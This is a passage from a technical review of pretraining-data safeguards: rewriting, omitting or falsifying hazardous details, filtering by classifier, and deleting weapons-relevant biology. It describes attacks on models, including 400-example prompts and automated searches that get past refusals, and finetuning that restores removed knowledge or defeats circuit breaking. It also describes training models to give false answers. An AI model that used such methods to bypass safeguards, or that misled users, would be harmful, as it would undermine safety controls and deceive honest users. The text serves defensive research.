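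In Yandex's test, discarding the original pages and training on rewrites alone gave half the improvement of training on both. Rewrites alone still did better than repeated originals, so this result gives little reason to think that rewrites are safe if they preserve the facts. But Yandex's larger training runs suggest that a fact becomes harder to learn as it makes up a smaller share of the corpus. A long lesson that mentions a dangerous quantity once, among pages of ethics and history, could therefore make that quantity harder to learn.

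The balance can differ for each detail in a document, since it depends on how many of the rewritten versions keep that detail. Suppose a developer turns 20 copies of the bread recipe into 20 different history lessons that all describe the order of the steps but omit the amount of salt. A model trained on the lessons might explain the order better than one trained on the copies, and even apply it to an unfamiliar kind of bread, but it would not have learned from them how much salt to add.

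## Rewrites that change the facts: omission, abstraction and falsehood

A rewrite that changes the technical content can reduce what a model learns about a procedure. The rewriter can omit details, summarize them in general terms or replace them with false ones. The table applies these methods to the earlier bread recipe, which calls for 10 g of salt and 7 g of dried yeast.

| Method | Example | What it removes | What it keeps | How it can fail |
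|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Mix 500 g of flour with 350 g of water, salt and yeast." | The amounts of salt and yeast | The other details | Other pages supply the amounts |
| Abstraction | "Bakers let a dough of flour and water ferment, then bake it." | All amounts and most steps | The general method, and the fact that it works | An experienced baker fills the gaps |
| Falsehood | "Mix 500 g of flour with 350 g of water, 90 g of salt and 7 g of dried yeast." | The true amount of salt | The other details | The true amount survives elsewhere, or honest bakers use the false one |

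### The dispute over two influenza papers

Governments and scientists argued about omission long before anyone rewrote training data. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Both teams had produced viruses that could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for influenza in people. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent expert committee, to review the papers before publication.

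The board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the papers to explain the research's public health benefits and the laboratories' safety measures, according to the official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). This explanation resembles the context a safety rewriter adds, but the board relied on omission to stop anyone from repeating the experiments.

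Board members defended this advice in the journal *Science* in January 2012. They argued that the public would benefit from learning that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, which nobody had known before these experiments, but that the details could help a person, organization or government make a similar virus. They agreed unanimously that the risk of harm exceeded the benefit of full publication, and they called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

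People who worked on influenza resisted the advice. Fouchier's team revised its paper but disagreed with the recommendation, according to CIDRAP's December 2011 news report, *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. In February 2012, the World Health Organization convened 22 participants, who read the full and shortened versions of both papers. Some noted that the teams had used no novel methods, so knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing. Participants also thought the details would help health agencies recognize dangerous changes in viruses already circulating among animals. No secure system existed for sending the details only to the people who needed them, and the group concluded that omitting them was not viable for these two papers.

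The US board met again in March to consider revised papers, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term. It also expected the details to help with surveillance, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation.

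The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. It also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. In April, the US health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health accepted the majority's advice.

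This reversal is weak evidence against omission in general. The majority changed its mind about what these papers would enable, but still wanted the researchers to leave out anything that would help someone build a highly dangerous, airborne virus. The whole board also called for a way to share sensitive findings with selected researchers and health officials.

Omitting details from training data does less harm than omitting them from a journal, because human researchers can still read the original document. A developer that keeps its model's weights private could also restore the details for some users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a restricted database only for trusted users, which is close to the controlled access the board wanted.

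### When a reader can fill the gaps

The objection that experts could work out the missing details also applies to models. If one recipe leaves out the amount of salt, a model may have learned it from others. Omission therefore works best for details that appear in very few documents and don't follow from general principles. It works badly for standard techniques, which was the problem with omitting details from the influenza papers.

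The protection from abstraction also depends on how easily someone can test guesses. Suppose a baker begins with eight possible amounts for each of the four ingredients, which makes 8⁴ = 4,096 possible recipes, or 12 bits of uncertainty. A vague summary that still narrows each ingredient to two amounts leaves 2⁴ = 16 recipes, or 4 bits. If only one works, a baker who tries them in random order will find it after 8.5 loaves on average.

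A computer can try 16 versions of a short program in seconds, but a single failed attempt in a biology laboratory can take weeks. Omitting the same amount of detail from a summary could therefore offer much more protection in biology than in cybersecurity.

A summary that is too vague for a beginner may be all that a specialist needs. The participants in Geneva were thinking of knowledgeable scientists, whereas AI developers' capability thresholds often concern people with little training. A developer who wants summaries "too general to act on" has to decide whether that means too general for a beginner or for a specialist.

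Even a very general summary reveals that something is possible. The board wanted to publish the basic result that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and a capable group might find that useful even without the methods. This matters less when everyone already knows that an old procedure works.

Maini and colleagues used a form of abstraction in an early summary prompt, which they abandoned, and their refusal dialogues come closer to omission.

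### What a false detail adds

Replacing a detail with a false one removes no more information than omitting it, at least for a reader who knows what the rewriter did. Suppose a baker considers eight amounts of salt equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If the rewriter has replaced the true amount with one of the other seven at random, the baker can rule out the printed amount, which leaves seven possibilities and log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of uncertainty. If the rewriter always doubles the amount, the baker can halve it to recover the true one.

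Falsehood gives extra protection by misleading a reader who trusts the text. A model that has thoroughly learned a false amount may give it even if the true one was also in its training data. An attacker who gets past the model's refusals would then receive instructions that fail, and might waste weeks looking for the mistake. Falsehood could therefore be more useful than deletion against a beginner.

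### The corrupted biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether false text could strengthen deletion. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce two corrupted versions of a collection of 24,453 documents on proxy biology, the subject their filters had removed from the training data.

For the subtle version, Claude was instructed to change only material at college level or above. It replaced numbers, technical terms and names with wrong ones that a non-expert would find plausible. For the blatant version, it kept the main subject of each paragraph but replaced the information with wrong numbers and high-school vocabulary about the parts of a cell. The result was supposed to be somewhat nonsensical, and a sample passage calls a bacterium a "mitochondrial virus".

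The researchers then mixed the corrupted documents into the annealing phase. When they later finetuned the models on real proxy biology, as an attacker might, the models seemed to learn it slightly more slowly, judging by multiple-choice questions. Against the other attacks, adding the false documents was no better than deletion alone and sometimes made the models less resistant. The false documents also often raised the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge.

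O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false biology documents raised biology scores by making the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit weaknesses in the test. Even the model with the strictest filtering got 49.1% right on the shortcut questions, which models can answer from the options alone, compared with 34.7% on the others. If this explanation is correct, the gain should come mostly from the shortcut questions, and it would not mean that the models had learned anything dangerous.

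The corrupted papers could also have restored some true biology that the filters had removed, because the prompt for the subtle version told Claude to preserve common knowledge. Claude may have missed some details it was supposed to change. O'Brien and colleagues point out that false text can't teach a true fact if it is written correctly, but a rewriter working through thousands of technical papers will probably make mistakes.

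Their other explanation is that Claude rewrote each passage separately, so the documents did not all give the same false account. Suppose 20 pages give the amount of salt in bread, and a rewriter puts a different false amount on each of 18 pages but misses the other two. A model that learned these proportions would give each false amount a probability of 5% and the true amount 10%, so the true amount would still be its most likely answer. If the rewriter had used the same false amount on all 18 pages, that amount would have a probability of 90%.

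O'Brien and colleagues also tried false text as a defense against harmful requests in general. They finetuned two of Maini and colleagues' models on answers that complied with harmful requests but gave subtly wrong instructions. This was largely ineffective against attempts to get harmful answers. The models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the test mostly measured how readily they complied, so it adds little evidence about technical knowledge.

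Deletion has worked better when combined with a different method. Glarou and Jaggi trained their filtered models not to predict medical text, which made medical knowledge much harder to restore. They also report that the trade-off between this protection and performance on ordinary text improves as models get larger. Their method trains the model against the real text, so no one has to invent a false version of the subject. But they worked with medicine in general, so the two experiments don't compare the methods on the same material.

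### Why Anthropic's earlier test looked better

O'Brien and colleagues were surprised by their result because researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had already reported a success. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document finetuning, the method from the disclaimer experiments, to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku false information about four dangerous topics: a toxin, an illegal drug, an incendiary weapon and a break-in at a high-security laboratory.

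The finetuned models still refused direct requests about these topics. The researchers then used a long prompt with 400 examples to get past the refusals, and the models almost always gave the false information. A different attack, which automatically searches for text that makes a model comply, produced only false answers, but it failed on the original model. The finetuned models scored slightly worse on a general safety test (0.90, down from 0.96).

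The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Trained on filtered text | Finished assistant that could already know the facts |
| Subject | A broad field of biology | Four narrow topics |
| False text | Separate changes to each passage | Documents built from a consistent false account |
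| Main test | Can the model identify the true answer? | Does the model give the false answer after an attack? |

Consistent documents probably helped, as they did in later experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Writing a consistent false account is practical for four topics but would be much harder for a whole field, where changing one fact affects many others and any true document left in the corpus could contradict the false one.

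The difference in tests may matter as much. Wang and colleagues' result is good evidence that false text can change what a model says under some attacks, but they did not rule out that the dangerous knowledge remains in the model's weights even when it gives false answers.

### Errors that reach honest users

False text can mislead anyone who asks about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues prompted Claude to take particular care to corrupt information on medical microbiology, epidemiology and laboratory protocols. Doctors, vaccine researchers and public health staff need correct information on these subjects. If one in 10,000 people who ask about a laboratory method intends harm, a model that gives everyone the same false answer misleads 9,999 honest people for each attacker.

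False answers do less harm on topics that a model refuses to discuss. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a user had to get past a refusal before seeing the false instructions, and few honest users would do this. But a model can't refuse every question about dual-use knowledge without becoming useless to specialists, so they would encounter false answers in their ordinary work.

An omission can also lead to errors, as when Rathi and Radford's filtered model described bone cysts as bacteria. But consistent false training also teaches the model to repeat the same error and support it with related claims. A researcher who checks an answer by rephrasing the question might get the same false answer and become more confident in it.

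Teaching a model false information may also damage its knowledge of related subjects. Wang and colleagues found no drop in college chemistry scores after teaching false information about the toxin and the drug, but they say this needs more study. They also ask whether a malicious user could check the model's answers against other sources, and whether a model with search tools would correct itself. Some falsehoods would be obvious without checking, such as the orange juice and crushed mint leaves listed as ingredients in the answer they print about the incendiary weapon.

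Their recommendation to be open about the method makes this problem worse. They want any developer who uses it in a widely available model to announce this publicly and to tell the model that some of its training was false, though not which facts. They worry that models might otherwise come to distrust what people tell them. But a public announcement would also warn attackers to check every answer and give honest users a reason to doubt correct answers about the same subject.

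### Testing a rewrite as a form of deletion

Omission and abstraction protect against a procedure by keeping some of its details out of the training data, so they work as partial deletion. A false rewrite also deletes the true detail from its document, but it adds a competing claim. In the experiment that compared adding a false claim directly with deletion, the addition gave no clear benefit.

A developer should therefore test such a rewrite in the same way as a deletion. This requires three models trained on the same corpus, except that the hazardous documents stay unchanged for one, go through the rewriter for another and disappear for the third. If S is a model's score on questions about the procedures, the rewrite's share of the protection from deletion is

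share = (S with originals − S with rewrites) ÷ (S with originals − S after deletion).

Suppose a model scores 60% when trained on the original text, 50% when trained on the rewrite and 30% when the text is deleted. The rewrite lowers the score by 10 points and deletion lowers it by 30, so the rewrite provides one third of the protection that deletion does. A share above 1 would mean that the rewrite worked better than deletion. The corrupted biology papers often raised the scores of filtered models, which means a share below 1.

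The test questions should not include answer options. They should cover the exact quantities and steps that the rewriter was meant to remove, because a model could score well on general questions by using details that the rewriter kept on purpose. The developer then has to finetune the models, as an attacker would, and repeat the test.

False rewrites need a further check, because a model that gives the wrong answer may still retain the correct one. Wang and colleagues suggest finetuning the model to tell the true facts from the inserted ones. A developer could do this with half of the facts and test the model on the other half. If the model can pick out the true versions in the second half, the rewrite has left the knowledge in the weights.

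## Where weapons-relevant procedures appear in training corpora

Many dangerous procedures appear in ordinary technical documents written for legitimate purposes, such as research papers, patents and software. A classifier that looks for hateful, violent or criminal language may miss these documents. If a developer deletes or rewrites only the pages the classifier flags, the documents it misses stay in the corpus unchanged.

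### Kinds of document that carry procedures

The link between documents and benchmark knowledge is clearest for research articles. O'Brien and colleagues report that the proxy biology papers accompanying WMDP include those on which the benchmark's biology questions are based. Even the abstracts of these papers can contain specialist facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions that an expert could answer from memory but a novice could answer only after reading one of the abstracts.

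A paper's methods section adds the procedure, listing materials, quantities, conditions and steps so that another laboratory can repeat the work. In this style, the bread recipe might read: "We combined 500 g of wheat flour with 350 g of water, 10 g of sodium chloride and 7 g of dried yeast, and incubated the mixture until its volume doubled."

Textbooks cover established techniques and explain the reasons for each step, which makes them more useful to a beginner. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) gives some evidence that textbook-style writing covers much of what WMDP tests. In that study, a language model wrote textbook chapters on biology, which served as the material for a second model to unlearn. With one unlearning method, the second model's biology score fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, not far above guessing.

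Patents can be very detailed because patent law generally requires applicants to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Security researchers publish write-ups that explain how a software flaw works so that others can fix it, and sometimes include code that demonstrates the flaw. In a code repository, the program is itself the procedure, and it would run exactly as before even if a rewriter changed every comment.

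Forum threads can include troubleshooting that formal documents often omit. Someone describes what went wrong, others suggest causes, and the poster may report which suggestion worked. Some forum posts are abusive or openly criminal, but a thread about a failed experiment usually reads like any other request for technical help.

### A methods section under two classification schemes

A neutral methods section would probably score 0 on the safety scale that Maini and colleagues use to decide which pages to rewrite. It could score 5 under the criterion for "promotion or instruction of illegal or harmful actions", but only if the scorer inferred from the science that the steps are harmful. The scoring prompt lists "WMD" as an example reason for a score, but none of the criteria describes what a weapons-relevant procedure looks like.

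Deletion has the same problem as rewriting when both rely on this score. A page that scores 0 is not rewritten, and it also stays in the corpus if a developer instead deletes every page that scores above 0, as Maini and colleagues did for their comparison model.

A second scheme separates the subject of a page from its intent. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) label each page in five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. In each category, a page is Safe if it has nothing to do with the harm, Topical if it discusses the harm neutrally, and Toxic if it promotes the harm or helps people commit it. They want developers to remove Toxic pages and keep Topical ones, so that a model can still learn from news reports and medical advice.

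None of the five categories covers weapons-relevant knowledge. A biology methods section would probably count as Safe in all five, and the scheme explicitly classifies ethical-hacking tutorials as Topical. The other placements below are inferences from the written criteria.

| Document | Safety score, 0 to 5 | Safe, Topical or Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Racist rant without instructions | 4 or 5 | Toxic |
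| Guide that encourages fraud | 5 | Toxic |
| News report that briefly mentions a weapon | 3 | Topical |
| Ethical-hacking tutorial | 0, or 5 if the scorer sees it as harmful instruction | Topical |
| Neutral methods section with dual-use steps | 0 | Safe |

The news report ranks as more harmful than the methods section on both scales, although only the methods section contains steps someone could follow.

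Mendu and colleagues also trained a classifier, HarmFormer, to apply their labels. Most of the pages it wrongly flagged as Toxic described hateful statements or harmful events without endorsing them, which suggests that it responds partly to the harmful words themselves. The same tendency would make it more likely to miss a dual-use methods section, which conveys potentially harmful information in harmless words.

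HarmFormer does fairly well at its intended task. On a test set that GPT-4o labeled using the researchers' prompt, 88% of the pages HarmFormer called Toxic were labeled Toxic, and it found 81% of all pages with that label. But these figures don't measure how well it detects dangerous science, because the labels don't include that category.

A developer could add a criterion for dual-use procedures to either scheme. The scorer would then need enough technical knowledge to recognize such a procedure, which is harder than noticing a slur.

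### What a filter for biology removed

O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents by subject, using a list of biological terms and, in some versions, a classifier trained on expert-labeled papers. They then examined random samples of what the filter removed from the annealing data. Most of the removed documents were research papers or web pages.

| Source | What they found in the samples | Example |
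|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Biomedical, public health and virology research | Review of possible causes of Crohn's disease |
| Web pages | Scientific papers, and false alarms about COVID-19 | News story about oil prices |
| Wikipedia | Articles on drugs and antimicrobial resistance, and false alarms about pandemics | Canceled basketball tournament |
| StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums | Mostly false alarms | Question about making software hard to reverse-engineer |
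| FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers | A summary of an article on Ebola, and a clear false alarm | Translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring |
| Camel, a set of science questions and answers | Mostly biology related to the target | Answer about improving an antibiotic |

None of the printed examples is hateful, threatening or criminal in tone, so a filter for toxic language would probably have kept them. Many of them are harmless. Where a tone filter removes too little, the subject filter removes too much, including ordinary medicine and pandemic news along with the material it is meant to catch.

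The researchers examined only a modest number of documents and did not measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training corpus, because labeling enough documents would have been too difficult. Their samples show what the filter removed, but not which dangerous documents it missed or what format those documents were in.

Almost all of O'Brien and colleagues' expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, so a classifier trained only on them might have missed the same knowledge in a lecture or an exam. They therefore had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each hazardous example as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and trained the classifier on these as well. For the lectures, they instructed the model to use a conversational tone but keep all technical terms and numerical data. Maini and colleagues' templates also turn pages into lessons and talks. O'Brien and colleagues treated the reworded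 documents as just as hazardous as the originals.

Documents about one subject can also contain knowledge of another. A history of baking might give a full recipe in one paragraph, and a filter meant to remove recipes might miss it if it judges whole documents. Glarou and Jaggi point out that token filtering can remove medical passages from documents that a document filter retains. Their document filter removed 20% of the tokens in their corpus of educational web pages.

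*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two filters for biology on Wikipedia. One removes only articles classified as biology, while the stricter one also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. The stricter filter catches more of the biology in neighboring fields, but it also removes a lot of unrelated knowledge.

### Why the annealing phase matters more than its size suggests

Annealing used only about 9% of the tokens on which O'Brien and colleagues trained their models, but a larger share of its text was on the target subject than in the main phase. Their classifier, when set to remove only documents it scored as more likely hazardous than not, removed 0.94% of the main pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. Given their document counts, these rates put nearly a third of all the flagged documents in annealing.

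The difference comes largely from the choice of sources. Half of the annealing tokens came from ordinary web pages and 22.9% from research papers. Developers favor scientific text at this stage because it improves a model's knowledge. Mendu and colleagues' results suggest that selecting for quality also increases the share of pages that discuss harmful subjects soberly. They labeled 10.6% of pages in FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, as Topical, compared with 3.4% in Common Crawl, which is largely unfiltered.

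Timing probably adds to the effect. Chang and colleagues found that a model partly forgets what it learned from a passage as it trains on other text, and no other pretraining text follows the annealing phase. O'Brien and colleagues also raised the learning rate again at the start of this phase, so each batch of text moved the weights further.

The annealing mixture also contained many questions and answers. These could make facts from research papers easier to extract, as they did for invented facts in the biography experiments.

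These figures may overstate how much annealing matters for other developers. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than the mixture they used as a guide, because they wanted their unfiltered model to do well on WMDP. Their classifier was trained mainly on papers, so it may also detect dangerous knowledge more easily in papers than elsewhere. They filtered both phases in every filtered model they compared, so their results don't show how much each phase contributed to the model's knowledge.

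The papers were also short, averaging about 370 tokens, so most were probably abstracts, which report findings but few practical steps. A developer who anneals on the full text of papers would include many more methods sections.

### Tracing an answer to its source

The document types above are mostly educated guesses about where a model learns dangerous procedures. A more direct approach is to trace a correct answer back to the text the model learned it from, but *NanoKnow* (2026) describes locating the source of a fact in a model's pretraining data as an open research question.

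Searching the corpus for the words of an answer doesn't work well when the answer is short. *DebugLM* (2026) tested whether a keyword search could identify which training dataset a model's response came from. It succeeded for 96% of responses based on a set of medical conversations, but for none of the responses to WMDP questions. The WMDP responses were very short, and a short string such as "10 g" appears in countless unrelated documents.

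Data attribution instead estimates how much each piece of training text affected a model's answers. *Bergson* (2026) presents a software library for this purpose and includes a biosecurity experiment. The researchers finetuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the hazardous part of the WMDP text collection. They then estimated each token's influence on the model's answers to the Robust subset of WMDP's biology questions.

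To check the estimates, they retrained the model without the most influential 10% of tokens. Its loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. Some parts of a hazardous document therefore contribute much more to a model's answers than others, which supports removing passages or tokens instead of whole documents. But most of the text in this experiment was already about the target subject, so the researchers did not have to find a few dangerous pages among hundreds of millions of ordinary ones.

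*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which influential training examples supported an answer without stating the fact in question. For example, an answer about salt in bread might depend heavily on pages about pizza dough. A model might therefore still be able to guess a fact after a developer deleted only the documents that state it, but deleting every influential document could remove a lot of harmless text.

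### Chemistry, computer attacks and other languages

The measurements so far mostly concern biology or general harm in English. The closest figure for computer attacks comes from Mendu and colleagues, who labeled 3 million pages from three web corpora. In Common Crawl, they labeled 0.8% of pages Toxic for illegal activities. Hacking made up about a third of that Toxic material across the three corpora, which suggests that roughly 0.3% of Common Crawl pages are Toxic because of hacking. This figure excludes neutral tutorials and security write-ups, which they labeled Topical, and it doesn't show whether the Toxic pages contain working methods.

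The biology filter can't fill this gap because O'Brien and colleagues trained its classifier with texts on offensive cybersecurity and chemistry as examples of documents to keep. This was sensible for a biology filter, but a developer would need new labeled examples and a new classifier for each of those subjects.

Chemistry is probably harder to audit because its harmless and sensitive topics overlap. A useful audit would count procedures separately for papers, patents and textbooks, since a developer might include one of these sources and leave out another. For computer attacks, it would also have to cover code repositories, which a sample of web pages may barely include. Neither Mendu and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues provide such counts.

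Another gap is text in languages other than English. Mendu and colleagues studied only English pages and left other languages to future work. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on an English web corpus and trained their classifier only on English text, which they suspect caused some of the false alarms on translation exercises. For the same reason, the classifier could miss a procedure written in Russian or Chinese. A multilingual model may learn the procedure from that text and then explain it in English, at least if it shares knowledge between languages as well as Slocum and colleagues' models did.

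### Access tiers for biological data

A developer can only filter documents that are already in the corpus. Another approach is to control access to dangerous data before it becomes generally available. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data about pathogens. They sort data by what a model could be expected to learn from it:

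| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered by the higher levels, which includes most biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, including their ability to jump between species |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread |
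| 4 | Changes that would make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form |

Level 0 data would remain unrestricted, and controls would tighten at each higher level. For especially sensitive data, the researchers propose trusted research environments, where approved scientists bring their programs to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. The scientists could not export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. During an outbreak, governments would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen causing it, so that the controls don't slow the response.

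The main models to protect are those trained on genetic sequences or protein structures. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), such models can't recognize intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. A genetic sequence has no tone or moral purpose that a rewriter could change, so recontextualization can't protect this kind of training data, though withholding it may.

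Bloomfield and colleagues cite early evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did poorly on some tests involving human viruses. Later finetuning on human viruses improved its predictions. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and reproduce. If models can learn dangerous traits from less restricted data, the restriction levels would need revision.

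*BioTIER* (2026) makes a similar proposal for written exchanges with chatbots. It recommends that developers remove one class of biological content from pretraining data and have models refuse requests for it from almost everyone. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get a second class, and everyone could get the rest. This would avoid treating all dual-use biology alike, but it depends on reliable user verification, which developers do not yet use systematically for biosecurity.

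Both proposals classify material by what it could help someone do, so a neutral tone would not exempt it. But controls on new data can't withdraw papers, patents and code that are already public, so developers still have to find the dangerous procedures in them before training.

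## What deletion does to a model's hazardous knowledge

When developers delete documents about a hazardous subject from the training data, the model knows much less about that subject and is slow to relearn it. In the best-documented experiment, the model's recall of biology used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge fell to the level of guessing, while its scores on unrelated tests changed little. But a filtered model can still use hazardous text in its prompt. Most of the evidence also comes from fairly small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

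### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. All the models had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens, but some trained on filtered text. Where a filter left too little text, the researchers repeated a small part of what remained. Because the amount of training was the same, differences in the models' biology scores should come from the content of the text.

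The filter had two stages, and the first was a list of keywords. A language model picked out scientific terms from 15,231 of the proxy biology papers that accompany WMDP and checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences across their biology papers were in the proxy papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics". A document with two or more of these terms went to the second stage, a classifier that estimated how likely it was to contain proxy knowledge.

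In a test that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents with proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any. A strict version of the filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. A milder version also deleted every flagged document in pretraining, but it used the classifier in annealing, where it deleted 4.96% of documents. Even with the classifier in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to training computation.

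The table shows the results for all four combinations. Random guessing would score 25% on the two biology tests, the Robust and Verified Cloze subsets of WMDP. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and the general average combines it with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
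|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. They may have picked out some correct answers that they couldn't produce, learned from documents the filter missed, or used clues that the researchers failed to remove from the options.

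O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored lower because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They finetuned the unfiltered model and one of the filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 percentage points on the biology questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so the filtered model's lower score seems to reflect missing knowledge.

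Filtering did little harm to other abilities. Strict filtering lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and milder filtering hardly changed it. However, these averages might not show a loss in virology.

### How long the effect lasts under further training

Deleting knowledge from an open-weight model offers little protection if someone can easily put it back. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested tamper resistance, meaning how much further training a model withstands before a removed or suppressed capability returns. They finetuned the models on the proxy biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as existing safeguards added after pretraining could.

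Circuit breaking, the main safeguard compared with deletion, trains small additions to a finished model so that its internal activity stays the same on harmless text but is scrambled on hazardous text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than deletion on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden.

The two methods differed much more after the researchers finetuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not rise. Circuit breaking likely failed because it leaves the knowledge in the weights, where even unrelated changes can make it accessible again.

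Circuit breaking worked better against prompts that included 16 example questions with their answers. A model with both safeguards withstood this attack and also the tampering that defeated circuit breaking alone, so developers have good reason to combine the two safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large amount of finetuning in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run it could probably train for longer. The researchers expect good data to be the greater obstacle, because truly hazardous documents would probably be even harder to collect than WMDP's expensive proxy papers.

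An attacker who had collected enough of these documents would already have the procedures in them. Finetuning could still help an attacker who didn't understand them, but it would be less useful to someone who lacked the information.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons content

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways to detect harmful documents:

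- a small language model finetuned on harmful and harmless examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written set of rules
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with rules that covered a different aspect of these weapons
- a comparison of how well an ordinary model and a model specialized in harmful text predict a document
- a very cheap classifier based on words and pairs of neighboring words
- a search for names associated with these weapons

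They scored all of these except the name search using F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful documents that get flagged):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues built had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.98 on their own test, which gives an F1 of 0.61. In Anthropic's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the written rules did best, at 0.96. Running it on an entire corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the data with the finetuned small model, which scored 0.94.

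They then pretrained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered text, using the same number of documents for each. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of WMDP's questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly. Math results were noisier.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction. They measure it against the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing, which would score 25%:

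(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%.

The raw score fell by only 2.9 percentage points, or about 9%. Subtracting the score for guessing makes sense, because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. By the same formula, the four filters in the table removed 35% to 50% of the advantage on the multiple-choice questions, and 84% or more when the options were hidden.

The unfiltered Anthropic model had little knowledge to remove. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of 33.7% means it knows about 12% of the answers, and a score of 30.8% means it knows about 8%. Some of that apparent knowledge could come from clues in the answer options. The experiment shows that filtering had an effect, but not how well the filter would work for a much more knowledgeable model.

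Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well on a test but filter poorly. Adding the prompted Claude model as a second check slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions compared with no filtering, even though this classifier had the best F1. They suggest that real documents differ from the generated ones used to compare classifiers. They left the filtered model's resistance to finetuning for later work.

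### Deleting tokens instead of documents

In experiments on medical text, Rathi and Radford compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, which can spare the harmless parts of a page. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and chose biology as a related subject that the models should retain.

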